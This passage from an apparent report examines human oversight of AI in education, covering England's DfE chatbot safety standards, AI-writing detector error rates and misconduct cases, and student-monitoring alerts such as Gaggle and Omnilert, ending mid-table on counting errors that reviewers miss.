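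### AI tutors without a person approving each message

Other trials have tested AI tutoring without the kind of approval that Eedi's tutors gave, though none was designed to measure the effect of oversight. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomly assigned science students in England to four weeks of practice and feedback on the AI platform Medly or to their usual revision. Medly users scored 2.56 marks (0.33 standard deviations) higher on a 35-mark test. However, 30.7% of the 929 students did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group. AI marked the tests and teachers then checked the marks, so errors that the teachers missed could have affected the scores.

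In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors planned and taught lessons for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and their students learned about as much as students with human tutors. This is evidence that current models can teach without a person editing their messages, but it is much weaker evidence that they can teach 13-year-olds this way, since 13-year-olds are less likely to be studying by choice.

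A less favourable study by Cambridge University Press & Assessment found AI maths teaching "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports that the tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. These studies used different tools, students and tests, so they do not show whether adding a reviewer would have helped. Testing this would require a trial in which some students got a model's messages directly and others got them only after a tutor approved them.

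Students may also say very little to an AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that the median student in their US trial messaged Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A teacher who reads these messages will learn little about what the student understood.

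### England's product safety standards as a monitoring system

If nobody approves a chatbot's replies, the product has to block the worst ones itself and tell staff when something needs their attention. The Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, set out how products in England should do this. The department first published them in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are mainly for suppliers, but schools can use them when choosing a product. They are not statutory, as Chantler-Hicks notes in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*.

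| What the product should do | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|
| Record students' prompts and the replies | Staff, through reports on use and trends |
| Block harmful content and explain why to the student | "Local supervisors", a term the standards leave undefined |
| Detect disclosures that suggest a safeguarding issue | Local supervisors, and the safeguarding lead if the risk is high |
| Report when students get the system to do their thinking | Teachers |
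| Record time spent, suggest breaks and lock at a hard limit | A teacher or administrator, who must reset it |
| Detect distress and direct the student to human help | The safeguarding lead |

#### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading happens when learners hand a tool the thinking they were meant to do themselves. The DfE expects products to start with hints and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It also expects them to count actions that suggest offloading, such as clicking a button to reveal the solution, pasting text into an answer box or accepting a long auto-complete suggestion.

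These actions are easy to record but hard to interpret. The software would count a student who pastes in their own notes as offloading, but not one who types out an answer from a chatbot on their phone. It also has little basis for telling a genuine attempt from a guess if students mostly send bare answers, as Khanmigo's users did. A teacher should therefore treat a high count as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof that the student avoided the work.

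#### Time limits

Under the DfE's standards, products should include default time limits, though the DfE does not specify how long these should be. When a student reaches a hard limit, the system ends the session and blocks the student until a teacher or administrator resets the limit. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. This is one of the few places where the standards give staff direct control over a conversation.

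#### Human-like and flattering behaviour

The DfE does not want products to imply that they have emotions, consciousness or an identity. They should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that make them seem like people, except in short educational role-play exercises. They should also avoid flattery such as "That's a brilliant idea", unjustified confidence, and attempts to keep a student talking.

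Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said that AI which mimics human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children, Chantler-Hicks reports. In *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a set of DfE training videos, Peter Reeves of the Cavendish Education Group describes students who reported speaking to adults on their phones. This raised safeguarding concerns until staff found that the "adults" were WhatsApp's AI. It happened outside school, on a product the school had not chosen.

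The instructions given to LearnLM in the Eedi trial would conflict with these rules, which came out after the trial ended. A school can check these rules more easily than most of the standards, because anyone who uses the product for ten minutes can see whether it has a human name or praises everything.

### One student's message, from detection to a member of staff

Suppose Maya, who is 15, is doing her homework with her school's maths chatbot. At 9.40 in the evening she types that she doesn't get any of it, that no one will help, and that there is no point in her being here.

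The product logs the message and the time, and its detection software then has to classify whether the message shows distress. The Department for Education lists several signs that fit, including negative emotional language, phrases such as "no one will help" and spikes in night-time use. But "here" in the message could mean the top maths set, and the department's standards do not specify how many signs should trigger an alert. A low threshold would identify more students in danger but also send staff more false alarms.

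Maya gets a reply within seconds, and no person has approved it. Under the standards, the reply should direct her to people who can help, such as her family, a teacher or a crisis service. It should not agree that no one will help her, suggest a diagnosis or encourage her to keep the conversation secret.

If the software rates the risk as high, it alerts the school's safeguarding lead. The product should not have gone live until the school had entered that person's contact details and someone had confirmed them, but the details may since have gone out of date. If the lead left in July and nobody updated the settings, Maya's alert will go to an inbox that nobody opens.

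In this case the lead reads it at 8.10 the next morning. To judge it, she needs Maya's exact words, the messages before them and the time. She may also know about things the software has no data on, such as a recent death in the family or a falling-out with friends. She talks to Maya before the first lesson and follows the school's child protection policy in deciding whether to call home or bring in other services. If Maya's maths teacher saw a warning on a dashboard first, the teacher should have told the lead straight away. The DfE tells staff in its training to act immediately on any concern about a child's welfare.

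The whole chain depends on the software recognising the message, since without an alert staff have no particular reason to open Maya's log.

### When nobody at school is reading

The lead first saw Maya's message more than ten hours after she sent it. If she had sent it on a Friday evening, the gap could have been a whole weekend. The standards require suppliers to send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale", but that timescale applies to sending the alert, not reading it. They also expect products to detect night-time use, but don't require schools to have anyone on duty at night.

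A school has three realistic options outside staffed hours. It can switch the chatbot off, which removes the evening help that may be the reason for having it and could lead students to use general chatbots instead. It can pay people to read alerts at night, which a large group of colleges could afford more easily than a small primary school. Or it can leave the chatbot on and make sure students know that no one at school will read their messages until morning. The last option costs almost nothing, but a school that chooses it should also make sure the chatbot's reply includes a crisis service that is open at the time.

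Hard time limits can make the problem worse. If Maya reached hers at 9.41, the product would lock her out, and the teacher who could reset it might be asleep. The standards do not cover what should happen when a student in distress reaches the limit. A supplier could design the product to show sources of help after it stops answering maths questions, and a school should ask whether it does.

### Privacy against detection

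To detect distress, software has to process everything that students type. To limit this intrusion, the DfE says that products should store only the data that monitoring and safeguarding require, and that only authorised staff should have access to it. It also says that reports to teachers should describe how much personal and emotional information a student shares without disclosing the information itself.

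This prevents Maya's maths teacher from reading about her family. But a report of high emotional engagement could describe a crisis or a long complaint about maths, and someone has to read the messages to tell which. The school could give teachers the summary and let the safeguarding lead read the flagged message and those just before it. The standards do not specify who should read what, so schools and suppliers have to agree on it.

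The DfE also refers suppliers to the data protection regulator's rule that children should clearly know when someone is monitoring them. Some students will write less as a result, or take their worries to a chatbot on their own phone, which will not alert the school. Staff may then see fewer worrying messages and wrongly conclude that fewer students are worried. The standards add to this difficulty because products are expected to detect distress without inviting conversations about feelings, although students may raise their feelings unprompted.

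### Products that meet the standards only on paper

Suppliers mostly judge for themselves whether they meet the DfE's standards. Nine days after the DfE updated the standards, Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table explaining how its own product met each one. Two of its executives had worked with the DfE on developing the standards, so the company had a head start. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* explains the standards to schools, using the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye, as the example. A supplier that gives a talking product a human-sounding name has to decide whether the name implies personhood, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

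People can also disagree in good faith about what the wording means. The DfE is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, through the university's *Call for Submissions*.

The EDDS Institute audited ten widely used education technology platforms in the UK between September and December 2025 and gave its findings to MPs on the Education Committee. It compared suppliers' documents with technical evidence and with how the systems behaved. Suppliers typically had the right policies but could not show working controls to match. In several cases, the auditors found weak or undocumented safeguarding controls and little evidence of security testing. Rules for AI features were often underdeveloped or missing.

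The institute has not named the platforms, so a school cannot tell whether it uses one of them. The audits also came before the January 2026 update, used the institute's own criteria and covered more than chatbots. The institute carries out audits itself, so it may have an interest in recommending more independent auditing. The central finding is still plausible, because a policy document is much easier to produce than a reliable alert.

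Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) examined how five AI tools used in education, including MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Character.AI, affect children's rights. They reported that chatbots taught false facts and that MagicSchool AI switched on tracking cookies by default for users as young as 12, despite the company's claims about safety and privacy. The cookies exposed these users to tracking by advertisers from adult websites. A teacher who read every chat would not have found the cookies, because they do not appear in the conversation.

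Both audits are useful, but no published figures appear to show how many messages like Maya's a school chatbot detects, or how many of its alerts reach a person in time. Testing this would be fairly simple. A researcher could write several hundred messages, some showing distress and others only sounding like it, send them through student accounts and record which led to an alert. The supplier should not see the messages beforehand, or it could adjust the product to pass.

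*AI Classroom Tutors*, a government web page, describes a national benchmark the government is developing to test how AI models respond to teaching and safeguarding situations. It is at an early stage, and for now officials do not intend it to help schools choose products. It would also not show whether a school's alert reached the right inbox, because it tests the model's replies.

The government has chosen eight companies to develop AI tutoring tools that could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. A professional body for tutors fears these tools will lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). In November 2026 the DfE set out further proposals on the safety of education technology, including AI tutors (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*). A week later the education minister Paul Waugh told MPs that schools should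 not use AI chatbots (Tes, 2026, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*). He presumably meant general-purpose chatbots, since his department is paying for AI tutors that students will talk to.

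## Accusations, risk scores and safety alerts about students

A student can ignore a poor hint from an AI tutor. But if software flags the student for suspected cheating, a risk of dropping out or a suspected gun, other people decide how to respond, and they may act before the student knows about it.

| Software | What it takes in | What it produces | Who is meant to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
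| AI-writing detector | A submitted text | A label or percentage, sometimes with highlighted passages | A lecturer, then a misconduct panel |
| Exam proctoring | Webcam video, sound and screen activity | A list of moments that look suspicious | An invigilator or lecturer |
| Dropout prediction | Attendance, marks, logins and sometimes family background | A risk score or coloured band | A tutor or manager |
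| Message scanning | Writing and images on school accounts or devices | An alert, often with a screenshot | The supplier's staff, then school staff |
| Gun detection | Images from security cameras | An alert with the image | Safety staff |

A person reviewing a gun alert can look at the image and judge whether it shows a gun. Most other reviewers have a harder job. A lecturer cannot tell from an essay who wrote it, and a tutor cannot tell from a risk score whether an apprentice will leave.

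### What AI-writing detectors measure

Because a language model picks likely next words, its text tends to be predictable, a property known as low perplexity. It also tends to vary less from sentence to sentence than human writing. Some detectors measure these properties, and others learn which features distinguish human from AI text by training on large collections of both. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text more predictable, so detectors may mistake it for AI text.

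*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism checkers, cannot provide evidence for their results. A plagiarism checker can show a lecturer the copied passage next to its source, whereas a detector gives only a score, with nothing to compare the essay with.

The score is also easy to misread. Turnitin, which many universities use, shows the percentage of an assignment that it attributes to AI. A score of 84% does not mean there is an 84% chance that the student cheated.

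### How often detectors are wrong

Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) summarises one test in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy, and another in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-written.

The best commercial AI detectors are now much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the detector Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human writing. They also found that only Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy.

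How often an AI detector wrongly flags human writing depends on its settings as well as on the tool. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled one as AI. But GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts. A university that wants to catch more cheating could make the same changes without realising how many more honest students it would accuse.

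Editing can also change a detector's result. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. The share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flagged ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

Even a detector that correctly identifies AI use can lead to a false accusation. Suppose one student writes an essay and uses AI to correct the grammar, which the course allows, while another has AI write the whole essay. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), commercial detectors often flag both. The score does not show how each student used AI, so the lecturer has to find out.

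### The arithmetic of a false accusation

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and an honest student submits 20 essays during a degree. Each essay has a 0.99 chance of escaping a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 escape is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

About 18% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once. At the 0.5% error rate that Pangram achieved, the figure would still be 9.5%.

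A detector's false flags are unlikely to be independent, because detectors respond to style and a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Suppose a thousand honest students each submit 20 essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 200 essays. If the errors were independent, the flags would fall on about 180 students, most of whom would get only one. At the opposite extreme, ten students would have all 20 of their essays flagged and the rest would have none. A misconduct panel might treat 20 flags as overwhelming proof of cheating, even if they all came from the same mistake about the student's style.

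How far a lecturer should trust a flag also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 essays in 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 90 of those and nine honest ones, so one flag in 11 is false. If only ten are AI-written, the same detector flags nine of those and about ten honest ones, so slightly more than half the flags are false.

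### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) told lecturers in its staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, to use the result from Turnitin's AI detector as an initial flag and not as the sole evidence for an allegation. However, documents obtained by the broadcaster ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*).

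The documents record nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". They count allegations, whether or not the student had cheated, and ACU would not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused. It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That share does not measure the false alarm rate, because a panel may dismiss a case against a student who cheated, or find against an honest student who cannot prove their innocence.

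One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she did not get a graduate post. A paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin rated as 84% AI-written, gave the university dozens of pages of evidence that he had written it. When he asked for more evidence against him, the university sent him a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended.

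ACU told the ABC that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's flag was the only evidence. Under its own guidance, lecturers should not have referred those cases. The guidance also treated some weak signs as additional evidence, including an absence of typing errors, though a careful student with a spellchecker may make none. A fabricated reference is strong evidence because a lecturer can check that the source does not exist. A lecturer who has already seen a high score may give weak signs too much weight.

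The reviewers were also short of time. In a letter to one student, the university cited the high volume of referrals and a lack of staff. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

The University of Melbourne has a similar rule, but interviews by the student magazine Farrago suggest that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. Students cannot see the score or the highlighted text, according to the university's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*. The university argues that critics often cite poor free tools and wrongly assume that high scores lead automatically to allegations. This fairly answers some of the older tests, but it doesn't help a student who has to answer an accusation without seeing what prompted it.

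### Ofqual's advice on evidence and its warning on penalties

Ofqual gives exam boards in England similar advice. *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, an advice note published on 27 April 2026, says that boards should use detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and consider the risk of false positives and false negatives. The note creates no new rules. Ofqual also warns that moderators who concentrate on finding AI use may have less time and attention for their other checks.

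Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) says teachers should first ask the student to explain their thinking and describe how they did the work, then follow the school's malpractice procedures if concerns remain. This conversation can provide evidence that a detector cannot, such as a student being unable to explain the main argument of their own essay. It can also mislead, because a frightened student may explain honest work badly.

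Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, has warned that students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A level (Tes, 18 November 2026). Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) gives 1,125 cases in 2025 in which a student lost a whole qualification, but that figure covers every kind of malpractice. Almost half of the cases reported to Ofqual each year involve phones or other devices in exam halls, and the letter describes the number of detected AI cases as relatively low.

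Bauckham also acknowledged in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), published on the day of the warning, that it is "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" whether unsupervised work is entirely a student's own. Heavy penalties may deter cheating, but they also increase the harm when a panel gets a case wrong. Ofqual plans to propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, which could reduce the number of cases that depend on guessing who wrote the work.

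For now, teachers have to decide when to refer a student. In Schools Week's *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Bauckham says teachers look for an uncharacteristic style, an unexpected rise in quality or an unusually long submission. A student who has worked harder than usual could also show any of these signs.

### Proctoring software and the exam room at home

Proctoring software monitors students who take exams on their own computers. It typically records the webcam, microphone and screen, and flags events such as a second face, a voice or a student looking away for a long time. A lecturer or invigilator then watches the flagged clips. A student who looks away may be reading notes, thinking or checking on a crying baby, and the clip may not show which. The EU generally bans the use of AI to infer emotions in education, so the software could not lawfully infer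 that the student was nervous.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a study of 648 students in two online courses. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring than in earlier groups without it. Less cheating could explain the drop, but so could anxiety about the camera or differences between the groups. The result also doesn't show whether individual flags are correct.

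For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues asked six of 30 computer science students to cheat in a test. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who independently checked the recordings caught one. The students had unusually good technical skills and the software may have improved since, so the result is a poor estimate of detection rates in other exams. But it shows that a reviewer who watches only flagged clips can miss every cheat, and that watching all the recordings may not help much.

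### Why a dropout score is hard to call wrong

Dropout prediction software finds patterns in past students' records that preceded leaving, then looks for the same patterns among current students. A training provider might receive a risk score for each apprentice. If the scores are well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 apprentices with a score of 60% will leave unless something changes. The 40 who stay are not errors in the usual sense, because a score of 60% means that about 40 in 100 are expected to stay.

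A tutor cannot check a risk score in the way a teacher checks a mark, because if the tutor helps an apprentice who was going to leave, and the apprentice stays, the score looks like a false alarm in the data. The tutor can still check whether the reasons behind the score make sense. For example, the tutor might learn from a phone call that an apprentice stopped logging in on Mondays because the employer changed their shifts.

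Accurate scores may also do little for students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from an early warning system in the state. The system sorted students accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that information about students' schools and districts could direct help just as efficiently as individual scores. If so, instead of paying for individual scores, a college could support everyone on a course where many students struggle, without labelling anyone as likely to fail.

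### The arithmetic of a rare emergency

Safety monitoring has to find the few students in crisis among many who are not. Suppose a system covers 10,000 students, 20 of whom are in crisis. It flags 90% of the students in crisis and 2% of the rest.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | About 200 | About 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | About 9,780 | About 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

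The system classifies 98% of students correctly, but only about one in 12 of its alerts is genuine. Staff would need about 55 hours to check every alert at 15 minutes each. If they got used to false alarms and dismissed three of the 18 genuine alerts, 15 of the 20 students in crisis would get help.

Reducing false alarms would make the reviewers' job much easier. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of the other students, staff would receive about 20 false alerts and 18 genuine ones. A supplier might reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more of the students in crisis.

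Real systems can flag a much larger share of students. In Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students within a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One of them had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

### Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

In 2023, Lawrence Public Schools in Kansas bought Gaggle, software that scanned students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and drug use. The district told families that Gaggle combined AI with trained safety experts.

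Gaggle alerted a school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye (2025) analysed the district's records in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* and found that school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 about homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

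The figures are better than those in the worked example, because officials thought about a third of the alerts deserved attention. But an alert can deserve attention without involving an emergency, so this does not mean that about 400 students were in danger. The records also cannot show how many students in danger Gaggle failed to flag.

In one case, a person reviewed the alert only after the software had acted on it. Gaggle flagged photographs by students in a photography class for nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their online storage, and the students could prove that the alert was false only because some of them had copies on their own devices. Without those copies, the principal would have had to choose between the students' word and the software's label. The district later adjusted the settings to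 reduce false alerts.

Current and former students sued the district in 2025, alleging "drag-net searches" of everything they wrote, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. The district denied violating their rights. That summer, it let its Gaggle contract end and switched to another monitoring product, ManagedMethods. The students then asked the court to make the district answer records requests about the new software, the newspaper reported in *Students suing the school district over Gaggle seek court order*.

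### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, police pointed guns at a student even though the reviewers made the right decision. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

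| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrived |

Only central safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police. But Omnilert also sent alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", so the principal could raise the alarm separately. The police came in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, 17 minutes after safety staff had decided there was no gun.

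Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. In a television interview quoted by KVIA, he said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The Baltimore Banner reported that the company and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. It did in the narrow sense that Omnilert sent an image to people who could cancel the alert. But human oversight has to stop the wrong response as well as identify the error, and the cancellation did not stop it.

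The district responded by adding reminders to its annual safety training and telling principals to contact its safety director with any concerns. It could also have withheld alerts from principals until central staff confirmed them. That would have prevented this call to the police, but in a real shooting it would have delayed the warning to people in the building by a minute or two. A safer compromise might be to send the first alert to everyone but require central staff to approve any call to the police about it, unless the caller can see the danger.

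Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had contributed to the alert. The school system replied that alerts are based on objects, not individuals. That does not rule out bias, because the software could misidentify objects more often when some groups of people hold them.

A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

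### Distress during a misconduct investigation

The students at ACU described months of stress. Curtis and White (2026) tried to measure such distress in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. They asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal misconduct investigation. The 22 who said they had completed a questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation.

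More than half reported extremely severe anxiety, a level typical of the most anxious 2% of the general population. Half reported severe depression symptoms or worse, and only three of the 22 had normal scores on all the measures. One student whose case took about six weeks had to move back home temporarily because of the anxiety.

Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the students' distress. Students' written accounts support this, but the study had no measurements from before the investigations, and people may remember a bad period as worse than it was. The cases also involved every kind of misconduct, and some of the students may have cheated. The study is good evidence that investigations can be very distressing, but it cannot show how common this is or how much worse a false accusation based on software would be.

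Fear of accusation can also affect students who have not been accused. UK surveys cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* found that women worry more than men about false accusations. The surveys did not measure whether women are more likely to be falsely accused.

Universities can reduce some of this harm without deciding whether to use detectors. Curtis and White recommend shorter investigations, access to counsellors and no proceedings based on unreliable evidence. A nursing student in her final term might have suffered less if her university had investigated without withholding her results.

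### Does monitoring make students less willing to ask for help?

As with school chatbots, some students may write less openly if they know that software is scanning their messages. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, about six in ten students said they did not share their true thoughts online because of monitoring. The survey does not show that students ask for help less often, since a student may hide their feelings from software and still talk to a counsellor.

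The response to an alert may matter more to students than the scanning itself. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which triggered the school's monitoring software. Police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

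In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The published count does not show how many were necessary. Some may have prevented a suicide, but some may also have taught students that writing about despair leads to confinement. Sam Boyd, a civil rights lawyer, says many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic.

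Students also have reason to worry about who else can read their messages. According to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, reporters who requested records from schools received links that opened Gaggle screenshots without a password. In the screenshots, students had disclosed suicide attempts and other intimate matters. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but keeps the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly to alerts on their phones at night. Quick access may help a student in danger, but it also lets anyone with the link view the screenshot for three days.

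### The case that alerts save lives

Schools that use monitoring software say it has helped them find students in serious danger. Lawrence officials said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In West Palm Beach, Florida, a student reporter learned that Lightspeed Alert, a similar product, had detected a threat against a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted. Staff in Baltimore County showed a councillor examples in which, he said, Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes.

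These accounts are plausible. Software can scan messages at midnight, and a student may type something they would never say to an adult. In a statement that the Knight First Amendment Institute republished, Lightspeed says that trained people also check alerts to reduce false ones. But the accounts come from schools that chose the systems and suppliers that sold them, and suppliers rarely publish false alarm rates. Even a genuine alert does not prove that the software made the difference, because a friend or teacher might have noticed the student anyway.

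No published trial appears to have compared suicide attempts or violence in schools with and without these alerts. Such events are so rare in a single school that even a large district might see no clear difference within a year.

Supporters can reasonably argue that preventing one death would justify hundreds of false alarms, but that depends on how much harm each false alarm does. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts give her a chance to meet students she does not know, and a short conversation with her may do little harm to a student who has written a violent story. If a school sends every alert to the police, however, 200 false alarms could mean 200 students facing officers who expect to find a weapon.

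## How a school or training provider can organise checking that works

In Baltimore County, police came to the school even though safety staff had cancelled the gun alert, so the failure was organisational. Any school or training provider that uses AI has to decide which outputs need checking, who checks them, and what happens when someone finds an error. It also has to find out how many errors its reviewers miss, though few seem to do this.

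### What schools and colleges do now

The newest figures come from ISC Research, which surveyed 241 leaders of international schools in 64 countries and published the results on 4 December 2026. According to Prospectus' *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk*, half the schools had officially adopted Google Gemini, but only 7% had a formal AI risk assessment and 2% kept a register of how they used AI. In 62.7% of schools, the governing body had little or no involvement in AI strategy. One in five schools ran compulsory, structured AI training.

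Leaders also scored their own schools for readiness. Schools with a named AI lead averaged 2.85 out of 5, against 2.24 for the rest. The lead may have raised the score, but a school that already takes AI seriously is also more likely to appoint one. The 13 schools with six or more AI governance documents scored highest, at 3.37. Governance was part of the score, so writing documents probably raised it whether or not anyone used them. In the United States, half of middle and high schools have AI policies, but only 6% of teachers call those policies clear, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

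For Ofsted's *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025), inspectors interviewed leaders at 21 schools, academy trusts and further education colleges in England that had started using AI early. The interviews took place in January and February 2025. Most of the institutions had an "AI champion", typically a teacher with some expertise who trained colleagues and won over senior leaders. Many had a list of approved tools. Two had committees that approved new ones, and at one college the teaching, IT and data protection teams met monthly to decide on requests from staff. One headteacher ran a "pre-mortem", in which senior staff imagined that the AI project had failed and worked out why.

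These arrangements mainly control which tools staff may use, and do much less to control what happens when an approved tool makes a mistake. Leaders told Ofsted that AI outputs still needed human oversight, and they were more cautious about marking than about other uses. But most judged their use of AI by asking staff and students about it or by tracking how much staff used it, and neither method would show how many errors reviewers let through. The leaders were also enthusiasts describing their own work, and Ofsted did not interview teachers or students separately to check whether the arrangements worked as intended.

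Few of them had a long-term strategy. One college principal told Ofsted that "anybody who's telling you they've got a strategy is lying to you", because AI changes too quickly for any plan to last. That is a fair reason not to write a five-year plan, but a weaker reason not to list what staff are using AI for this term.

### A register of uses, sorted by harm

The list can be a simple spreadsheet. To fill it in, someone has to ask every department what it uses AI for, including AI features inside software the school already had. The Department for Education's leadership materials, *Using AI in education* (2025), explain how to do this audit. Governors can use the questions in the National Governance Association's *Artificial intelligence (AI) toolkit and policy builder* (2026), though the association developed it with Google for Education, which has products to promote.

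The school can then sort the uses by how much harm a wrong output could do and how easily staff could undo it. A register for a secondary school might include these entries:

| Use | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | When a person checks | Named reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary quiz | Small | Easily | Quick read before use | Class teacher |
| Feedback on practice essays | Moderate | Yes, with a new comment | Before release | Class teacher |
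| Homework chatbot | Usually small, sometimes serious | Partly | After release, from alerts and a weekly sample | Head of maths, and the safeguarding lead for alerts |
| Mark that counts towards a grade | Serious | Until results are final | Before release, after marking the work independently | Class teacher, with a second marker for large disagreements |
| Misconduct flag | Serious | Hard to undo after an accusation | Before anyone accuses the student | A trained senior teacher |

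Each entry needs the names of a person and a deputy, not just a department, so that it is clear who should check the inbox. The reviewer should also know what the job involves. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline cases. One of their main requests was for a clear explanation of their role and responsibilities.

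If an AI output could cause serious harm that staff could not undo, a person should check it before release. When nobody has time to check, the school should narrow the use or drop it. For example, a college could let software suggest marks for one short assignment per term and leave the rest to its tutors.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that survive checking:

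wrong outputs reaching students = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a tool drafts 120 messages to students and 5% of them are wrong. If a tutor reads them all and catches half the errors, 3 wrong messages still reach students (120 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 3).

Now suppose the tutor opens only a fifth of the messages, chosen at random, and still catches half the errors in those. That is only a tenth of all the errors (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The average number that get through rises to 120 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 5.4, barely fewer than the six that would get through with no checking.

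The same formula can compare ways to improve:

| Arrangement | Overall catch rate | Wrong messages that get through |
|---|---|---|
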